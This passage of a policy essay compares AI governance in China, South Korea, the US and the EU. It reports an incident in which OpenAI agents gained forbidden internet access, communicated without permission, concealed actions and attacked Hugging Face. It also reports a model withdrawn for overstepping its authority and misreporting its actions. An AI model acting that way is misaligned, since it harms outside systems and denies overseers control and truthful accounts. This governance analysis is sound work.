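
Local governments complicate central control of AI in China. In the same month as the national clean-up, Xiamen and Hangzhou published draft regulations to promote their AI industries, and Wuhan proposed measures to support AI agents, according to Merits & Tree. Risse observes that localities compete to show technological leadership and loyalty to the central government's development goals. The local offices that register AI apps work alongside governments that want those apps to succeed, so the offices may be tempted to overlook violations. However, these proposals do not show that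 the cities ignore safety rules, and Risse stresses that Beijing authorises the innovation zones and can redirect them. Local competition is more likely to delay a national order to stop than to defeat it.

### Coordination without one-party rule

From the 1960s, South Korea's authoritarian governments built a planning system in which officials set export targets and directed cheap credit to the companies that met them. The country continued much of this planning after becoming a democracy in 1987, but voters can now replace the government that does it.

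South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, both promotes and regulates AI. The science ministry draws up a national AI plan every three years, and a committee chaired by the president decides the main policies. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI or with "high-impact" AI in fields such as medicine and hiring. Developers of the largest systems must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and monitor safety incidents. The Act's enforcement decree identifies these systems partly by whether their training used at least 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold.

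The ministry may investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. That sum is negligible for a frontier developer, so the Act's effectiveness depends on whether companies obey the ministry for other reasons.

The South Korean government also influences AI developers by handing out resources. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by companies such as Naver, SK Telecom and LG, to build national AI models with computing power that the state would help provide. In January 2026 it dropped two of them after an evaluation. A ministry that decides who receives scarce chips can influence developers without fines, censorship or a ruling party that is above the courts.

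China and South Korea both have plans, subsidies, favoured companies and close contact between officials and managers, so these seem to come from state coordination. China's political tests for chatbots and the lack of any independent check on its ruling party come from one-party rule. It is less clear which of the two explains the requirement for approval before release. South Korea does not require approval for an ordinary chatbot, but democracies do require it for medicines and aircraft. A democracy could therefore use China's procedure to test for dangerous capabilities instead of political loyalty.

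South Korea's recent history supports this division. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol over his declaration of martial law. The Constitutional Court removed him the following April, and his successor, from the rival party, continued the country's industrial policy and expanded state investment in AI. However, two countries cannot settle the matter, because they differ in size, wealth and alliances as well as in regime type. South Korea has also never had to stop one of its leading companies from building a dangerous model.

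State capacity also matters, but the evidence for China's is weaker than its reputation suggests. McBride (2025) makes a reasonable case in *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* that competent administration will help decide which states lead in AI. He calls China's digital government "incredibly effective" but doesn't measure its effectiveness or compare how well different governments supervise AI developers.

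### Six AI systems under different regimes

If the abuses of AI in China came entirely from one-party rule, democracies could copy its methods of coordination with little worry. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, tested a related idea. They expected the features that help governments use AI for authoritarian purposes to vary significantly between regimes, and compared six systems:

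- Flock Safety's cameras, which read car number plates in the United States
- police vans with live facial recognition in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify targets in Gaza
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in Xinjiang, China
- Sfera, the facial recognition system in the Moscow metro.

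The researchers collected public documents, audits, interviews and investigative reports, mostly in July and August 2025. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state, including procurement, testing and launch. At each stage they looked for features that enabled any of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening accountability, controlling information or repressing people before they had done anything.

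These features appeared under both authoritarian and democratic governments. The platform in Xinjiang combines medical, biometric, location and communications data on Uyghurs, and officials have used simple rules rather than sophisticated predictions to decide whom to detain. Moscow's system began as a convenient way to pay metro fares, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. The American cameras also feed a huge pool of data, and informal sharing with private owners lets federal agencies get around state laws. Independent auditors found that British officers had wide discretion over when to use facial recognition. Israeli analysts were supposed to verify the targets Lavender suggested, but according to investigative reports they spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

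According to the study, dispersed power also carries risks. Central control makes abuse easier because fewer people can veto it, but in the American network, police, neighbourhood associations and the company share responsibility so loosely that nobody is clearly accountable for misuse.

The findings refute the idea that only autocracies build such systems, but they do not show that regime type makes no difference. Sania and colleagues recorded features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work, so their method could not detect the main advantage a democracy might have. They also treated the six systems as comparable despite enormous differences in scale and harm, and they warn against generalising from so few cases. Amsterdam's system is the only one of the six that officials are known to have formally dismantled, which they did after audits found bias. One case proves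 little, but it suggests that regimes differ in how they correct such systems, which a list of harmful features would not show. Elections also protect voters better than outsiders, and the people Lavender marked as targets had no vote in Israel.

### The six capacities in China and South Korea

| Capacity | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Strong access to companies, but weak protection for anyone who reports bad news | Powers to investigate, plus a free press and an opposition |
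| Authority | Very strong over domestic companies, though untested on frontier training | Moderate: fines are tiny, but subsidies and orders carry weight |
| Speed | Fast for narrow rules, slower for a general law | Fast in funding, cautious in enforcement |
| Correction of error | Good for details, poor for the party's own goals | Good, through elections, courts and the legislature |
| Restraint on the governor | Very weak | Strong, and recently tested |
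| Reach beyond borders | Large influence, limited control | Limited, mostly through access to its market |

China's rules for human-like AI services took effect just over three months after publication, whereas the European rules for frontier models became enforceable two years after the AI Act's adoption. China issues many of its AI rules as "interim measures" that each cover one subject, which makes them quicker to write and revise. It has moved much more slowly on a general AI law, which might bind frontier developers before they release their models.

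Those narrow rules also help China to correct technical mistakes. The safety framework changed within a year, and the NDRC official said that departments would regularly evaluate the new rules and update outdated clauses. But officials can more easily decide that a rule works badly than say that the race to lead the world by 2030 is a mistake. In South Korea, the legislature could overrule the education ministry without the ministry admitting that it was wrong. In August 2025, it stripped AI-based schoolbooks of their status as official textbooks, five months after the ministry had introduced them.

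China has influence beyond its borders because foreign companies that want Chinese customers must accept its rules, and because its technology is used abroad. Apple, for example, had to register its AI service before offering it on tablets and laptops, and trained a model specifically for China with Alibaba's support, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets* (2026). iFeng cites research by MIT and Hugging Face that put Chinese open models at 17.1% of global downloads over the past year, ahead of the American share of 15.8%. Risse notes that by 2019 researchers had found Chinese AI surveillance technology in at least 75 countries.

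Widespread use of Chinese open models does not give Beijing control over what users do with them. The Cyberspace Administration of China can stop an unapproved service from operating in Shanghai, but it cannot make someone in Brazil install a safety update. China's power over its developers therefore helps with open models only if it acts before they publish the weights. Its filing rules do not yet require a test for dangerous capabilities before publication.

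## Market-led governance in the United States

An American company does not need a licence to train or release a frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all based in the United States, so most of the world's leading developers largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to build or sell.

Federal officials examine some models before release, but only if the developer agrees. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that the Commerce Department signed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Commerce Department departed from this voluntary approach that month when it suspended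 Anthropic's models. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### How a market could restrain a developer

Supporters of market-led governance argue that a developer knows its models better than any official does, and will be careful with them if carelessness costs it money. That cost could come from published safety policies, reputation, liability, insurance and private audits.

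A safety policy sets out which dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first such policy for frontier AI in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Staff, customers and journalists can compare the company's conduct with its policy. But the company writes the policy, judges its own compliance and can change the text.

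A company's reputation matters because business customers can switch to a rival and researchers can leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). But customers can punish a company only for what they hear about, and the people harmed by an accident may not be its customers.

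Liability protects people who are not customers, because a developer that expects to pay for harm caused by its carelessness has a reason to spend money on precautions. But a victim must first find out who caused the harm, then usually prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the loss. American computer crime law mostly punishes people who break into systems intentionally, so it is poorly suited to cases where software breaks in without anyone telling it to. Two pending bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

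Liability also stops working when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November. That is enough to pay for almost any ordinary accident, but a severe pandemic could cost several times as much. Because a developer can lose only what it owns, it has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

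An insurer that has to pay claims has its own reason to demand precautions. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured when boilers often exploded and American law required few precautions. An insurer could ask an AI developer for evidence of its safeguards and charge more if they were weak. But boilers exploded one at a time, and often enough for insurers to learn what made an explosion likely. Frontier AI has a short record of losses, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Insurance also depends on liability, since a company that courts will not hold responsible has little reason to buy insurance.

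Private auditors could supply the information that customers, courts and insurers lack, but an auditor who wants repeat business from a developer has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed.

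### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known voluntary promise in the industry. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that promise when it took effect on 24 February, and the company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on a published plan for improving safety, regular risk reports and some outside review of those reports.

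Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. Every developer might prefer that all of them pause at a dangerous point, but a company that pauses alone loses customers and influence while its rivals continue and the danger remains. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", and reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

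Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the promise was always weaker than it looked. The company could revise the policy at any time, and earlier versions included a warning that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic has replaced hard commitments with arguments that it considers reasonable itself. He still prefers that the company change its promise openly rather than break it quietly.

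Both are partly right. Outsiders who read the policy as binding had overlooked its exit clause, but a promise that lapses when competitors refuse to follow is of little use in a race. The old policy also created what GovAI calls perverse incentives, because a company that must stop if a test reveals danger has reason to choose an easy test or interpret the result generously. Dropping the pledge may therefore have made Anthropic's reports more candid.

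The main evidence that competition caused the change is Anthropic's own explanation, and the company profits from being free to continue. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether competition forced a company to give up a promise or the company simply found the promise inconvenient. In either case, the remedy would have to be an outside rule that also bound the company's rivals. The policy has also kept changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision helps a company fix mistakes but makes its policy harder for others to rely on.

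### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent gain forbidden internet access in late May. The people who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not understand its wider significance, and OpenAI resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

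The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, noticed it before OpenAI did. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the first useful alert inside OpenAI to 19 July. OpenAI found its connection to the attack on 20 July and publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

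OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it, which counts in favour of the voluntary system. But it took a week to discover that its own agents had carried out a large attack. Supporters of market-led governance assume that a developer knows what its models are doing, and in this case OpenAI did not. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, and a supplier may hesitate to sue a customer, which would weaken liability as a restraint.

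Hugging Face published a technical account of the attack on 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. METR, which took no payment from OpenAI, found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. This was far more detail than any public authority had provided.

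OpenAI had set the limits of that investigation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at the company and examined mainly 7 to 13 July, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The agents had been communicating since May and remained inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but the researchers did not establish when OpenAI first knew of their behaviour or review how it had handled the incident. The researchers were unpaid, which gave them less reason to please the company, but the three of them could not examine everything in six days.

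Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation with a letter dated 9 September. He called OpenAI reckless for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour, complained that the company had redacted important details, and asked 16 detailed questions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI's answers were due by 1 October, eleven weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Hawley's accusation that OpenAI knew about the rogue behaviour goes further than the outside evaluators did. OpenAI's own account supports the narrower charge that some employees had seen warning signs and the company failed to pass them to the right people. AP reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its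 models. The European Commission was also sending its own requests.

A case in Australia shows how long a government may wait for a report. The access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, took place on 18 June, and the government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. It is unclear from the dates alone whether someone delayed the report or took most of that time to discover the access. A legal deadline would shorten a delay in reporting, but only better monitoring would shorten a delay in discovery. Either way, the government would have had no chance to protect patients in the meantime.

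### Pauses on the company's own terms

OpenAI slowed its work several times after the breach without an order from any public authority. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

In September another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting the models off from the internet, but did not announce the resumption until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

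OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

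These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably cost it money while it was competing closely with Anthropic, so they count against the view that a company will never slow down alone. They also cast some doubt on Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. However, OpenAI paused for weeks to repair faults it had already found, and it could expect to catch up. Anthropic's old policy could have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards remained inadequate, while rivals moved ahead. A voluntary system may therefore lead companies to pause for short repairs but still fail when safety requires a company to give up its lead.

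The pauses were not purely a product of the market either. They happened while senators and European officials were asking questions and Congress was considering stricter laws, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without that pressure. A supporter of light regulation could answer that the system should work this way, with the threat of a law making the law unnecessary. That argument is plausible as long as the threat stays credible and the company's failures become public.

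OpenAI also decided by itself when the danger had passed. On 22 October METR and Redwood disclosed that an earlier pilot review had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the new Astra model was released, describes a safety review before each stage of development, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This process is stricter than the one OpenAI had in July, when its best monitoring did not cover the tests that went wrong, but the company can still loosen it without outside approval.

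### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page agreement with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The public calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

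- internal monitoring of models during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and has any faults fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company solves the problems.

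On paper, the accord covers training, which European law mostly misses, as well as release. A company that follows it would also have to bring in an outsider and inform its board. Those steps might have led OpenAI to act on the warnings from May.

But the accord creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump described it as "morally binding", which gives nobody a right to enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method. None of its four layers includes publishing the audit, sending it to a government or stopping work when an auditor finds a danger. Each company can choose a lenient auditor and keep an unfavourable report within its board.

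The signatories promised to meet regularly and develop common standards. They also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord could become a first draft of binding rules, or it could give opponents of regulation a reason to call such rules unnecessary. Two months later, there was little public evidence of how well the companies were carrying it out.

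### State laws behind the voluntary promises

The states have gone further than the federal government, mostly by giving legal force to promises developers had already made. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. The company still writes the framework, and no official has to approve a model before release.

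Two other Californian bills from 2025 deal with auditors. An early text of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. This protection could attract developers who would otherwise refuse an audit, but a weak certificate would leave injured people worse off than no certificate. Certifiers that depend on developers for business might also compete by being lenient. AB 1405 addressed part of that problem by proposing a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

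| Measure | Main requirement | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | The state's emergency office receives reports and the attorney general can sue |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the financial regulator |
| SB 315, Illinois | Annual audits of frontier developers, from 2028 | Auditors |
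| SB 813, California, early text | Optional certification in return for a defence against lawsuits | Private bodies licensed by the state |
| AB 1405, California, as proposed | Registration of AI auditors | A state agency |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped that ban. The final act's fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which a company worth more than a trillion dollars could easily pay. The laws may affect developers more by creating a public record that investors and courts can use than through fines.

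SB 53's reporting requirement might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which this one did not. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. That clause might apply, because the evaluators found that some agents had concealed their actions. OpenAI would then have had 15 days from discovery to inform the state, but it announced the breach publicly in about one day. The law would not have shortened the week OpenAI took to notice the breach.

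SB 53 covers the internal use of AI models, which European law largely misses. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of this use and send summaries to the state, normally every three months, even if they never release the model. But the state would mostly learn what developers had concluded about their own models, and the law does not give officials the European Commission's power to examine the weights.

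The federal government has repeatedly tried to weaken or replace state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and that Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court that December. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC argues that a president cannot abolish state laws by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado's decision suggests that a legally doubtful challenge can still have an effect.

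Companies reasonably complain about conflicting state rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, told a panel in December that such conflicts are especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). However, the state laws on frontier AI apply only to a handful of the richest companies in the world, which can afford to comply in several states.

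Of the bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act would change the present system most. It would require audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Its first version would have blocked states from imposing their own substantive duties in the same areas. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. The bill had not passed by the beginning of December.

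### The six capacities in a market-led system

Developers have the most information, and outsiders see only what developers let them see. The July breach showed that even a developer may not know what its own agents are doing. Mandatory audits like those planned in Illinois would help, because companies could no longer refuse to be examined.

Companies have full authority over their own models and can use it within hours. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, faster than any court or ministry could have acted. But this speed helps only if the alert comes in time and the company wants to respond. Public authority is narrower. States can fine developers for breaking reporting rules, and the Commerce Department has shown that export controls can take a model off the market. Neither was designed as a general power to stop dangerous training, which the FRONTIER Act would create.

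Market-led governance corrects some mistakes well. Several companies try different safeguards, publish some of what they learn and change their policies in weeks, where a legislature might need years. OpenAI added new monitoring in response to its failure in July. This works when an accident leaves the company and its victims able to learn from it, but it protects much less against a first mistake that is too large to repair. Competition also discourages each company from slowing down, and no company can change the overall pace of AI development alone.

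The formal limits on government are strong. Courts, Congress and the states can all oppose the president, as the 99–1 vote showed. But in a market-led system, companies do much of the governing, and the public has few ways to restrain them. Citizens did not elect OpenAI's safety committee, and the Constitution's separation of powers and protections for individual rights mostly do not bind private companies. Voters can still demand legislation. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

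American developers sell their models around the world, so a California rule or a developer's decision in San Francisco can affect users everywhere, but people abroad have little say in either. The incident reports that SB 53 requires go to an office in California, even if the victims are Australian. The accord covers six American companies and places no duty on Chinese developers or on anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

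## Testing systems by reach, technological power and rights

The European, Chinese and American systems each have strengths that the others lack. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse builds a general test from this pattern. He argues that AI regulation serves human rights only where three conditions hold at once, and that China, the United States and the European Union each meet at most two.

### The three conditions

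- Governance reach is the practical ability to make rules for the main developers and users of AI and to enforce them. A government needs legal jurisdiction, an authority that can punish, and enough political or market weight to stop companies from going around the rules.
- Technological power means that a substantial share of frontier development, computing infrastructure and data is in the regulator's jurisdiction or subject to it. Without this, Risse argues, a regulator is always chasing systems that others built.
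- Rights commitment is a dedication to privacy, free expression, due process and similar rights that holds even when the state or a powerful industry would prefer otherwise.

Risse requires all three because each prevents a different failure. A government with reach but no commitment to rights uses its rules for repression. A country with advanced technology but little governance gets unaccountable systems whose harms spread across the population and are hard to see. A regulator committed to rights but without technological power writes principled rules for systems it cannot fully steer.

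| | Governance reach | Technological power | Rights commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | Weak | Yes, the greatest of the three | Serious deficits |
| European Union | Partial, through access to its market | No | Yes, the strongest of the three |

On paper, China's data laws resemble European ones, but national security and "social stability" override them. Risse's main illustration is Hong Kong, the place in China where local protections were most likely to survive. It had independent courts and a free press until Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. He points out that the United States lacks a comprehensive national privacy law, which more than 140 countries had by 2025. American privacy rules mostly cover one sector at a time, such as health or credit, while AI systems combine data from many sectors. He ranks the EU highest on rights but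 concedes that the AI Act permits some troubling uses of AI in policing and migration control.

"At most two" means that none of the three jurisdictions meets all the conditions, and some may meet fewer than two. Risse adds this clarification because he has written elsewhere about serious American failures on rights, so the United States may meet only one. That possibility complicates his remedy for the country, which is mainly stronger federal enforcement and a privacy law. By his reasoning, a government that gained reach without a firm commitment to rights would move closer to China's combination.

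### An unusual trilemma

Risse says that a country could in principle meet all three of his conditions. They therefore differ from an ordinary trilemma, in which any two of the options rule out the third. Economists' standard example is that a country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy. Risse sketches how each bloc might meet his conditions. The EU, for example, would invest heavily in computing power and its own models. For China he relies on pressure from abroad, because he suspects that the country's regulatory framework may be fundamentally incompatible with human rights.

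He keeps the word "trilemma" because these are the main existing regulatory models and the pattern is fairly stable. A country outside the three blocs must decide its position on each of them, and every choice has drawbacks. He also expects reform from within to be difficult.

The word makes the argument sound stronger than it is. Risse has made a version of the claim that no jurisdiction has everything it needs today, but he explicitly rejects the claim that none could. He also sets no thresholds. Europe, for example, has some frontier AI development, so whether it lacks technological power depends on how much is enough.

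### Can something else replace technological power?

Technological power is the easiest of Risse's conditions to doubt because it overlaps with reach. His definition includes AI systems that are "subject to" a jurisdiction, so a regulator with enough reach over foreign developers would have some technological power. This overlap makes it hard to tell how much a country loses by having no AI industry.

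How much technological power matters depends partly on whom the rules are meant to control. Police forces, employers and welfare offices commit many of the abuses that Risse describes. A country that builds no AI at all can ban its police from using facial recognition, and its courts can enforce the ban. Technological power matters more when the danger comes from how a company trains a frontier model.

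Access to a large market can replace some of that power through the Brussels effect. Risse thinks this works best when the company badly wants to stay in the market and the regulator can see what the company is doing, but AI training is hard to see from outside.

Chip controls take effect earlier, because a developer needs chips before it can train a model. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, though companies with American headquarters are exempt. American officials can therefore limit the computing power that a Beijing laboratory rents abroad, even though they cannot inspect the laboratory itself.

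A government can have this kind of leverage without frontier laboratories of its own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Europe therefore has more technological power than a count of its AI companies suggests, although the Dutch government, rather than the European Commission, licenses ASML's exports.

But chip controls limit only how much computing a developer can do, not how it uses that computing, unless the supplier makes safe conduct a condition of the sale. They also give customers a reason to find other suppliers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thinks China is probably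 many years behind, but he has a political interest in saying that the controls work. The other side can also retaliate. When the United States widened its export restrictions in September 2025, China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments then shelved their measures.

A regulator needs control over something the developer cannot easily do without, and control over access to customers or chips is sometimes enough. Technological power in Risse's sense is therefore probably not strictly necessary. It is still better for the regulator to have the laboratory in its own territory, because it can then send inspectors.

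### Rights and catastrophes

Risse's test concerns human rights and is a poor guide to whether a government could prevent a catastrophe. China might stop a dangerous training run and would still fail the test. A country could also pass the test and act too late, since none of the conditions covers speed. Technological power also does not guarantee that officials know what is happening. In July, OpenAI, an American company, took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

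A commitment to rights may still help indirectly, because employees and journalists who can speak freely are more likely to reveal a danger. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks*, which compares the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan, goes further and argues that only public rules, set in advance and independently enforced, could restrain companies and governments racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The race, it argues, gives them a reason to neglect safety, so they will drop voluntary guidelines and informal policies just when the stakes are highest.

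A statute is harder to abandon than a voluntary promise, but legislators can still amend it. When competition grew, Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise to pause, but the EU also postponed binding rules under political pressure. The quickest restraint on any frontier model in 2026 was an American export order that depended on officials' discretion.

Just Security also finds that none of the four governments seriously regulates the development of AGI. According to the article, the US government cares more about who controls powerful AI than about whether anyone should constrain it, and the Japanese government fears economic decline more than AI. The article calls the European rules on systemic risk "thin", which seems too harsh because the Commission can demand a model's weights, but the rules do not cover most of what happens before a model is sold. Risse's test would not reveal this shared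 weakness, because the EU would get credit for its commitment to rights whether or not its rules could contain a dangerous model.

### From jurisdictions to traditions

Even if Risse is right about China, the United States and the EU, his verdict does not automatically apply to their respective traditions of state coordination, market-led governance and rights-based regulation. Each jurisdiction is missing one of the conditions, but its tradition may not have caused the gap.

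One-party rule explains China's lack of independent checks better than industrial planning does. South Korea also plans its AI industry, but it has courts that can remove a president.

Europe is harder to judge, because having many rules and few AI laboratories does not show that the rules held it back. Just Security repeats the common complaint that heavy rules have slowed European innovation. If they have, rights-based regulation undermines the technological power it needs, and Risse's trilemma is closer to a real one. But the AI Act became law in 2024, when American companies already led the field, so it cannot have caused the original gap. Older data rules may have contributed, as may causes that have little to do with rights, such as Europe's smaller supply of venture capital.

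The American case fits its tradition best. Risse blames two decades of failed federal legislation on corporate lobbying and a belief that innovation is good in itself, both typical of market-led governance. Yet policy has also changed with the president. In October 2023 an executive order from President Biden required developers of powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, within days of taking office. The United States can evidently adopt such a duty and remain a market economy, but an executive order was too easy to revoke to make the duty last.

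### The middle way of Canada and Japan

Countries outside the three blocs may not have to copy any of them. After failing to pass a comprehensive AI law, Canada published a strategy called "AI for All" in June 2026. It combines narrow laws against particular harms with public investment, a safety institute and voluntary codes. Japan passed a general AI law in May 2025, but it contains no prohibitions or penalties. Instead, the government gives guidance and publicly names companies that don't follow it.

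Commentators usually place Japan and the United States near the middle of a scale from heavy to light AI regulation. Just Security argues that this scale "measures the wrong thing", because counting statutes reveals little about how governments control AI. Japan has a general AI law and the United States does not, yet the US government puts far more pressure on companies. When Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, the administration told federal agencies to stop using its technology and moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk", without relying on any AI statute.

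The article proposes a different scale, based on how much the law constrains the government's power over AI. At one end, officials act through published rules that people can challenge. At the other, they act at their own discretion, and a company can only sue afterwards.

| | Usual scale | How the government uses its power, according to Just Security |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Heavy | Binding rules published in advance |
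| Canada | Middle | Published procedures for the government's own use of AI |
| Japan | Middle | Guidance, with limited ways to challenge it |
| United States | Light | Purchasing decisions and export orders, at officials' discretion |

This is an improvement because it separates the two middle powers, which the usual scale puts side by side, and shows that a government can regulate lightly and still behave arbitrarily. It also corrects Risse, who describes the American problem as weak governance. In the dispute with Anthropic, the government had plenty of reach and used it against a company that refused to help with mass surveillance.

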